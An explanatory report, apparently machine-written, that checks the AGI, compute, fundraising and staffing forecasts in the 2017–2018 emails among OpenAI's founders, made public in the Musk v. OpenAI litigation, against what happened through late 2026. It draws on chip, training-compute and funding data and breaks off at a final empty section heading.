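# What OpenAI's founders forecast about AGI, compute and money in 2017–2018, and how it turned out

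## What the emails are and how they became public

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2017 and 2018, four of its founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed one another about what it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, a machine that can do most of what people can do. They guessed at the hardware they would need, the money OpenAI would have to raise, and its chances against Google, which owned the rival laboratory DeepMind. The private emails became public between 2024 and 2026 because Musk sued OpenAI and both sides used them to make their case.

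### OpenAI in mid-2017

In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, according to an email from Sutskever reproduced in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). It relied on donations. In 2015 Musk had urged the others to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By March 2024 the nonprofit had raised far less than that, with under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reported that Musk put his gifts at $38 million when he testified. OpenAI depended on him more in 2017 than those totals suggest. In Brockman's notes from late that year, which appear in *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026), Musk complains that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash.

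Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and co-chaired OpenAI with Altman, who was then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Brockman, the chief technology officer, did much of the hiring and management. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who had left Google to join OpenAI, led the research.

Two other people, Andrej Karpathy and Shivon Zilis, appear often in the emails. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's first researchers. In early 2017 Musk asked OpenAI for a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software. Karpathy was on that team, and Musk then recruited him to Tesla full time, so he was a Tesla employee when he advised Musk about OpenAI in January 2018. Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, talked to the other founders and sent Musk summaries of what they wanted. Some of their views are known only from her summaries.

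None of the forecasts defines AGI. The nearest thing to an agreed definition is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The draft that Altman sent Musk a week before publication used "creative work", a narrower standard.) Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips multiplied by time. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many small calculations at once, and most AI models train on GPUs. A training run is one continuous computation that produces a finished model. Inference is running that model to answer users. OpenAI had no mass product in 2017, and the emails are almost entirely about experiments and training.

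### The talks over a for-profit

The argument about money started with OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a competitive team video game. OpenAI was training a program to play it, beginning with a simpler one-against-one version. On June 12, 2017, Sutskever told Musk that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. He explained that a large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments, but not bigger ones. Now researchers could use hundreds of GPUs for a single experiment, so the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger than before. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion, which Google could easily afford but was an enormous sum for a charity.

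Musk said on July 13, according to Brockman's account that evening, that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman outlined a path: a nonprofit through the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at a date he marked only with two question marks. On August 11, the Dota program beat the world's best one-on-one players. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

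Six weeks of bargaining followed, mostly about control. Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to messages between Zilis and Brockman, insisted on an equity stake of 50 to 60 percent. On September 13 he proposed by email that he would appoint four directors and "unequivocally have initial control", with his influence falling to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen. Two days later a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. was registered. Musk had told his wealth manager to create it.

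On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman, objecting that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and they asked that all four meet that day. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

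OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the moment. OpenAI says that Musk withheld funding during the talks and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which the others did not want. In January 2018 they considered raising money by selling a new digital currency, but dropped the plan. Musk left the board in February, telling the staff at a farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control.

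### How the emails came out

Musk sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement. OpenAI replied on March 5 with a blog post that quoted a handful of emails, including Musk's December 2018 demand for "billions per year". The post also quoted an email that recommended Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow", but omitted the author's name. The court copy later showed that Karpathy wrote it.

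Musk dropped the state case and filed a new one in federal court on August 5, 2024. That November, exhibits in the federal case made public a much longer run of correspondence. It starts with Altman's first approach to Musk in May 2015 and includes Zilis's reports and the terms of a computing deal with Microsoft. On December 13 OpenAI published a larger selection of its own, arranged as a timeline. With this second post, OpenAI itself made public two of the best-known forecasts: the hardware figure in Sutskever's long email of July 2017, and Musk's email putting OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at 0%.

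More material became public in January 2026, when Musk quoted from Brockman's private journal in a filing and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts. The judge refused to decide the case without a trial that same month, Law360 reported.

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a nine-person advisory jury. Musk had dropped his fraud claims two days earlier. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, the remaining claims were breach of charitable trust (the claim that OpenAI had misused gifts made for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment, with about $134 billion at stake. Musk testified first, over three days, and the court released more exhibits, including more founding emails from 2015.

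On May 18, after about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The claim was late because Musk knew or should have known about the turn to a for-profit years before 2024 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*). The jurors decided only the question of timing, not the allegations themselves (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't help establish whose version of 2017 is right. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The reports from May cover only that announcement, and it is unclear whether an appeal is now pending.

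### How far to trust the record

The emails are valuable as evidence because they are dated, private, and written before anyone could know how things would turn out. But the public has seen only a selection, chosen by two opposing parties to a lawsuit.

Selective quotation changes how the September 2017 call notes read. Musk's filing quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in the fuller notes that OpenAI published, he asks how to get from a nonprofit to a company that is still philanthropic, a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI's framing also needs checking against the emails. In the timeline of its December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that the founders rejected Musk's terms that September, but in the emails underneath, two of them raise objections and ask for a meeting, and Musk breaks off the talks. OpenAI's extracts from the journal include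 a remark by Brockman from November 2017 that hurts OpenAI's own side: "the true answer is that we want him out".

Some of the emails that OpenAI released are partly redacted, including several that contain forecasts. The redactions include several lines at the end of Sutskever's July 2017 email, text after Brockman's hiring plan in his January 31, 2018 reply to Musk, and text in the middle of Musk's 0% email. Any of the redacted passages could qualify a forecast or be unimportant.

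The court's and OpenAI's copies also differ slightly, so at least one of them is not exact. In the court's version of the September 20 email, Sutskever and Brockman had been considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", a promise not to recruit one another's staff. OpenAI's version reads "(even the non-solicit agreement)". OpenAI's page gives the time of three successive replies as 2:17 that afternoon, while in the court copies they run from 2:17 to the following morning. None of these differences affects a forecast, and the two texts of the September 20 email otherwise match almost word for word.

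The senders' motives are a bigger problem than accuracy. Sutskever gave his hardware estimate in an email asking Musk for more GPUs, more staff and help with funding, so he had reason to make AGI look near and affordable. In early 2018, Musk and Karpathy called OpenAI's position hopeless while proposing Tesla as the remedy. Brockman sent his cheerful reply to a donor who had just threatened to cut his involvement to almost nothing. Musk's 0% email is a partial exception. He sent it ten months after leaving the board, when no offer was pending, although he still had a competing AI effort at Tesla.

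Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, wrote few explicit predictions. One reason may be that he avoided discussing some subjects by email. On December 17, 2018, he told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years and offered to discuss fundraising and hardware, but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". Most of the forecasts worth checking are therefore from Sutskever, Brockman, Musk and Karpathy.

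### How to check a forecast

Checking a forecast in the emails requires knowing what the writer predicted, by when, and on what condition. For example, in his update of June 12, 2017, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would solve one-against-one Dota in a month, meaning that its program would beat the best human players by mid-July. He attached no condition, though the same email asked for many more GPUs. The program beat the top players on August 11, about a month late.

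The larger forecasts are harder to check. Sutskever's sentence giving a figure of under $10 billion has no deadline, so the dates have to come from elsewhere in the email. Musk gave a sum, "billions per year", and a time, "immediately", but he was describing what OpenAI needed, so the amount it later raised cannot alone show whether he was right. His 0% forecast applied only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", so if OpenAI did change dramatically after 2018, its later success does not prove him wrong.

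## Sutskever's 2017 forecast of the hardware needed for AGI

On July 12, 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI". He estimated the cost of the hardware, predicted how fast chips would improve, and gave a range of years in which AGI might arrive.

By mid-2017 Sutskever put hardware first, a change from his earlier view. In February 2016 he had told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that top people produce those ideas and that massive clusters "play a less important role". He thought computers might also be too slow, but that there was no way to tell.

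### The argument

Sutskever began by arguing that slow computers might be why clever people had failed at AI for decades. People assume from those failures that AI is hard, but neural networks, one of the field's oldest ideas, had turned out to work once computers were fast enough.

He then claimed that breakthroughs consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. He attributed this to human psychology. If an experiment runs longer, researchers lose their train of thought and cannot improve on it quickly, and if it runs shorter, they simply build a bigger model. The models a lab can train in about a week therefore limit what it can discover. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that Sutskever co-created, roughly fits this pattern, since it trained for five or six days on two GPUs.

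The next step depended on a change he had described in his June 12 notes, which was that labs could now use hundreds of GPUs for one experiment. Before that, a university lab had much the same effective compute as Google. In the notes he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly and very little to running many at once. In the July email he added the examples of Google, which had used about 100 times the usual compute to let a program design an image classifier, and Facebook, which had trained an image model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency.

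Sutskever acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make a system use one skill to learn another, seek out new knowledge, find underlying causes or cope with unfamiliar situations. But he wrote that, given hardware that could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He compared this to physics, saying that physicists would quickly figure out how the universe works if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

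This last step is the weakest. Fast computers can be necessary for AGI without being enough, and the history he relied on includes only problems that researchers solved. A computer can also only test ideas that a person or program has come up with, whereas an accelerator produces new facts about nature. The most important idea of that year, the transformer, needed little hardware. Google researchers posted the paper introducing it, the design behind today's language models, on June 12, 2017, the day of Sutskever's compute notes. Their largest version trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs.

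Recent work supports a weaker version of his claim. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in method do little or even hurt in small training runs and help only in large ones. A lab with little compute could test such an improvement and wrongly reject it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%, and doubling labor alone by about 46%. The exponents are assumptions, but they give labor and compute similar weight, somewhere between Sutskever's positions of 2016 and 2017.

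### What he predicted

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. After that, OpenAI would have to raise its hardware spending exponentially every year, but he saw reason to think that AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". The text OpenAI published includes no calculation behind that figure, which is more than 800 times the $12 million.

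Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become 10 times faster each year for four to five years, until 2021 or 2022. He thought that in "as little as four years", an overnight experiment could use so much compute that, with the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of waking up to AGI. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments. Counting from July 2017, that puts AGI between mid-2023 and mid-2025. This range is the optimistic end of his forecast, because "as little as" makes 2021 the earliest date for the hardware. He did not hedge the two to four years in the same way.

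### Chips and training runs since 2017

Tenfold growth a year for four to five years multiplies speed by 10,000 to 100,000. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, rated its 2017 V100 at about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its 2022 H100 at about 990 trillion, an eightfold gain in five years. The gain is 16-fold if the H100 uses less precise 8-bit arithmetic. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reported research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, showing that performance per chip in large AI systems rose 1.6-fold a year. That rate gives a similar gain, roughly tenfold in five years.

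Sutskever may have been extrapolating from an unusual year. Nvidia had announced the V100 two months before his email, and it was about six times faster than the 2016 P100 on 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the jump was a one-time gain from adding circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks.

Read more charitably, the forecast refers to the total compute used in the largest training runs, which also grows when labs buy more chips or run them for longer. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that this total had doubled every three to four months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year, so the forecast matched the existing trend. Growth then slowed sharply. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took only about twice as much compute as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on OpenAI's 2018 chart.

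Growth resumed at a lower rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Sutskever had expected an increase that large in four years, but it took about six and started three years late. Most of the increase came from higher spending. The cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year over the same period, while chip performance per dollar has improved by only 49% a year since 2023.

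Labs also stopped using short training runs, at least for their finished models. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and may reach nine months around 2027. Researchers can still try out ideas in a week before training the final model for months, so this does not refute Sutskever's point about experiments. But longer runs make a large difference to how much training $10 billion can buy.

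Sutskever's $10 billion price may also have depended on his missed chip forecast. If it assumed chips 10,000 times faster than those of 2017, the same amount of compute would have cost over a thousand times more on the chips that arrived. The email doesn't show whether he made that assumption.

### What $10 billion buys

"Hardware" could mean the chips for one final training run, all the machines a lab uses for research, or everything it runs, including inference for customers. Estimating the cost of any of these requires a price per chip. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each matching the peak speed of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that a Memphis data center owned by SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, cost $35.8 billion for 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each, including the building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts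 the hardware cost of the first Colossus at about $7 billion. Epoch AI estimates its capacity in early 2025 at 200,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to about $35,000 each.

In real use, an H100 chip might deliver 4×10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, or about 3.1×10^21 operations in 90 days. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, and about 290,000 to finish in Sutskever's 10 days.

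| What the hardware must do | H100-equivalents | Cost at $32,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | $1.0 billion |
| 10^26 operations in 10 days | 290,000 | $9.3 billion |
| 5×10^26 operations in 90 days | 161,000 | $5.2 billion |
| 5×10^26 operations in 10 days | 1.45 million | $47 billion |
| OpenAI's research, end of 2025 | 870,000 | $28 billion |
| All of OpenAI's work, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | $56 billion |

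At $40,000 each, the chips for the two runs of 10^26 operations would cost $1.3 billion and $11.6 billion. The 10-day run is almost exactly at Sutskever's limit. Colossus 2's first cluster, which Epoch AI dates to October 2025, was about the size needed for it. The cluster had 278,000 H100-equivalents, cost $9.1 billion and could perform 10^26 operations in a little over 10 days.

These are the costs of buying the chips, which a lab can use for years, so a single run costs far less. Epoch AI estimates that owning and operating a large AI data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt. At Colossus 2's power use per chip, 32,000 chips need about 27 megawatts, so using them for 90 days costs under $60 million.

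A training run of 10^26 operations is realistic for 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less, including some that set new records. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the statement in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same ability with less compute. The forum writer backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the compute total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

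So $10 billion is plenty for the final run of most current Claude models, but that does not settle a claim about AGI. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as a commenter replying to backslashN pointed out. The largest known run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. More importantly, nobody has established that any of these models is AGI, and AGI might need much more compute, or much less if methods keep improving. The compute for the final run also excludes the experiments researchers ran to find those methods.

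The 2017 email was mostly about experiments, so a lab's research hardware is probably the fairest test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and training. Half the fleet would cost about $28 billion to build. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, as Sutskever would have expected.

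Some of that is for buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) attributes about $30 billion of every $44 billion in data center costs to computing hardware, which brings OpenAI's research share down to about $19 billion. The low end of Epoch AI's range for the fleet would make it about $14 billion, close to Sutskever's $10 billion after inflation since 2017, but the central estimate is well above his figure. He wrote that AGI "can" be built for under $10 billion, so a lab that spends less could still prove him right, but OpenAI has probably already spent more than that without building AGI.

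Including inference raises the total to $56 billion. This is the least fair test of Sutskever's forecast, because he was estimating the cost of building AGI, not the cost of serving about a billion users.

Single sites now cost several times his figure. Epoch AI projects that the cost of Colossus 2 will reach $58 billion in early 2027, and it expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost over $100 billion when complete. But a site's cost is not the price of a single model, because one data center can serve several users and run many jobs at once. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, for example, both use Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

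### The three-year milestones

Sutskever also predicted what AI would be able to do within three years, by July 2020.

| Forecast for July 2020 | Right by then? | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | No | Not by December 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | No | 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | No | From 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots | Arguably | Clearly by November 2022 |
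| No AI passes the Turing test | Yes | First strong pass in 2025 |

Some of these dates depend on the wording. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team, but a human had beaten OpenAI's entry in a different contest two months earlier. Google and Facebook showed fairly fluent chatbots in the first half of 2020, well before ChatGPT left no doubt that chatbots could be fluent. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a persona.

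Apart from the Turing test, Sutskever was mostly right about what AI would do, but he expected it about five years too early. Robotics is the exception, and his shorter-term forecasts about it were also too early. In June 2017 he promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls, using a learning algorithm called HER. OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in October 2019, 28 months after his promise, using a different algorithm. It closed its robotics team in 2021.

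The July email contains an even bolder promise, that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Adversarial examples are images with small, deliberate changes that fool a classifier, and researchers still have not solved the problem. Brockman was similarly confident about safety, telling Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve it, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Methods for keeping AI systems under control are still imperfect.

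### Self-play and language models

Sutskever expected AGI to come from self-play, in which programs learn by competing against each other. In his June notes, he called it "a key path to AGI". Each program's opponents improve as it does, so there is always something harder to learn. He wrote that self-play gives researchers "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can reward very complex strategies. He expected the final experiments on the way to AGI to take place in a simulated world full of competing agents. Brockman still called this a credible path in January 2018, citing Dota and AlphaGo.

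Larger experiments worked well for games. Sutskever had predicted that the five-player version of Dota would need experiments at least 10 times larger than the one-on-one version. By mid-2018 OpenAI was using about 128,000 processor cores for it, compared with about 1,000 a year earlier. In April 2019 its program beat the world champions, though it could only play Dota.

The general-purpose systems came from language models, which first learn to predict human-written text. The 2017 plan had little about language beyond the chatbot milestone and a project in which agents invented their own language. In his December 2018 update, Altman reported fast progress on language and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the next year.

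AI developers later brought back learning by trial and error as a second stage of training. Kaplan describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, teaches an already trained language model to solve science problems and write code. The effect can be large. Radar Digital reported that three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, although it was worse at predicting text than GPT-4.5, which scored 137. Sutskever was partly right that practice would take AI beyond imitation, but he did not foresee that the practice would start from a model of human writing.

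### The dates for AGI

Sutskever's forecast range ended in July 2025, and no system had met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter by then. He had allowed two to four years of experiments after the necessary compute arrived, so its late arrival may partly excuse the miss. If the $9.1 billion cluster of October 2025 counts as the machine he had in mind, the same reasoning would now put AGI between 2027 and 2029.

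On January 31, 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". Read as a forecast, this sets a deadline of January 2028, which has not yet passed. Strictly speaking, though, Brockman was reporting how well their pitch to donors and investors worked, and the pitch was only that AGI could happen by then, not that it would.

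Some current forecasts are at least as bold. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI keeps speeding up AI research and the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year, by late 2027. Her evidence is an investigation of Anthropic by her employer METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR attributed 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute. If he is right, the speed of research depends on the supply of chips, much as Sutskever argued in 2017, and the acceleration could slow if growth in that supply slows.

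Sutskever has since moved away from that argument. He left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he did not believe 100 times more scale would transform everything, and that the field was returning to an age of research. He pointed out that AlexNet had needed two GPUs and the transformer no more than 64. He now estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or 2030 to 2045.

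## The forecasts of how much money OpenAI would need

According to OpenAI's 2024 account, Brockman and Altman planned to raise $100 million when they founded OpenAI in 2015, but Musk thought that figure would sound "hopeless". By the end of 2018, Musk was telling them they needed billions of dollars a year.

### The estimates, 2017–2018

On August 28, 2017, during the talks over a for-profit, Zilis sent Musk notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data center alone would cost that much. Zilis suggested an initial raise of $200 million to $1 billion, her guess at what would satisfy them.

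After the talks collapsed, the founders disagreed about how much OpenAI could raise as a nonprofit. On September 22 Zilis passed on Altman's account. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to "10's of millions". He added that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm promise.

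Brockman had spoken to more potential backers by January 31, 2018. He told Musk that they had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments, according to emails OpenAI published. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI should try its best to stay a nonprofit, although a nonprofit cannot sell shares. By March Altman was working on a compromise, an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. Four or five large companies were interested.

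In December 2018, Altman estimated that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even allowing for "aggressive growth". Nine days later, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

The emails from 2017 only partly support OpenAI's later statement that everyone understood that year that it would need billions of dollars a year. Sutskever's $10 billion figure was a total for hardware, and he asked for no more than $18 million for the next twelve months. The founders agreed that costs would grow enormously, but only Musk insisted that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

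### Karpathy's case for Tesla

Karpathy gave the most detailed argument about money, in an email to Musk late on January 31, 2018. He began with DeepMind, which had operating expenses of about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and might by then be spending half a billion a year. (DeepMind's accounts for 2017 show about $442 million.) Alphabet, Google's parent company, had earned about $20 billion in 2016, so it could afford this even if DeepMind brought in nothing.

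He strongly suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and might be sufficient. He wrote that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and that any lab could quickly copy a published idea. A poorly funded lab that published its research might therefore make things worse, because Google would apply the same ideas on a larger scale. He said OpenAI was "burning cash", and he did not think its funding model could ever let it compete seriously with Google, "an 800B company".

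Karpathy then considered the alternatives. He thought turning OpenAI into a for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment. But building a product from scratch would distract from research and take a long time, it might never reach Google's scale, and investors might push the company in the wrong direction. He expected a partnership with Apple or Amazon to fail because the companies were too different.

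The remaining option was Tesla, which already had a supply chain and cars with onboard computers and internet connections. Karpathy compared these to the first stage of a rocket. The second stage would be full self-driving, which he thought OpenAI's researchers could help finish in about two to three years. Tesla would then sell many more cars and trucks, and the revenue would pay for AI research. Its market value would also rise, apparently to hundreds of billions of dollars (he gave no unit). He saw nothing else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

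He forecast that self-driving would arrive between early 2020 and early 2021. In October 2020 Tesla gave a few customers a test version that still needed a driver watching the road. In June 2025 it began carrying paying passengers in Austin, with an employee in each car. It started removing the employees from some of the cars in January 2026, about five years late, and the service was small and limited to one city.

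By 2022, Tesla could have paid for a large AI laboratory without the self-driving cars that Karpathy thought it needed. Its market value had passed $1 trillion in October 2021, on sales of electric cars and investors' hopes for more, and it earned $12.6 billion in 2022.

He was wrong that OpenAI had no other route. Investors reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), more than one and a half times the figure he gave for Google. A product also took less time than he feared. OpenAI built ChatGPT around a model it already had, and about 100 million people were using it within two months. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, also managed without a carmaker. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026),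 a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting.

Karpathy's forecast could still prove right, because he specified "sustainable" and his decade doesn't end until January 2028. A valuation is only what investors think a company is worth, and OpenAI still depends on their money. It expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

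### What OpenAI raised

Altman's caution about donations was closer to the truth. OpenAI received about $130 million in donations, roughly 30% of it from Musk. Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had given $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), but his sworn figure of $38 million is more credible and fits OpenAI's own account.

The nonprofit never raised hundreds of millions of dollars. But it turned to investors in 2019, so Brockman and Sutskever's determined effort to find donors never really happened. They were clearly right that investors were keener than donors. The capped-profit company launched that March with backers including Hoffman and the venture firm Khosla Ventures. It capped their returns at 100 times their investment, twice what Altman had first considered. Four months later, Microsoft alone promised more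 than seven times what all the donors had given.

| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft |
| 2021 | About $2 billion | Microsoft |
| January 2023 | About $10 billion | Microsoft |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft and others |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | SoftBank and others |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and others |
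| November 2026 | $11 billion so far | UAE investors and Coatue, reportedly |

The dates are those of the announcements, and the money often came later. Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment by September 2025. Microsoft's first $1 billion was at the top of the range in Zilis's notes, though it came almost two years after she wrote them. Because of that investment, OpenAI never had to test whether its existing money would last the two years Altman had predicted.

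OpenAI has not yet listed on a stock market. In August 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would do so in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

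### The compute bill

Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's compute had cost about $30 million in 2017 and would cost $50 billion in 2026 (Rooprai, 2026, *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*). That is about a 1,700-fold increase in nine years, or 2.3-fold a year.

The starting figure is uncertain. OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 lists only $7.9 million for cloud computing, which would make the growth about 6,300-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. Brockman may have been counting hardware purchases, or the full value of discounted computing. In 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

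| Year | Compute bill | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | Brockman's testimony |
| 2022 | $416 million | Figures given to investors, including the cost of data |
| 2024 | About $7 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 2025 | About $18 billion | Leaked accounts, partial |
| 2026 | $50 billion | Brockman's projection |

On these figures, OpenAI's costs rose about 1.7-fold a year until 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 3.3-fold a year after that.

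Research has taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute spending than inference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $2 billion on inference. The best evidence for 2025 is a set of leaked accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reported that research and development cost $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for compute. The direct cost of providing OpenAI's products, mostly inference, was $7.5 billion. The Microsoft payments and product costs imply a split of roughly 60% research to 40% inference, though this leaves out research compute from other suppliers. If the same split holds in 2026, about $30 billion will go to research and $20 billion to inference.

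OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. By July it had raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

### Staff

The founders also expected the staff to grow quickly. In July 2017 Sutskever planned to grow from 55 people to 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020. He wrote that OpenAI was now "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". Six months later Brockman proposed 100 people by the end of 2018, 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020.

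OpenAI had around 100 staff in March 2019, so Brockman's first target was about right. Hiring then fell far behind both plans. The company had about 120 people in early 2020, 375 in January 2023 and 770 that November, and it did not pass 900 until about 2024. Compute had become the main expense instead. In 2022 OpenAI spent $89 million on staff, about a fifth of what it spent on computing and data.

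### Did OpenAI need billions immediately?

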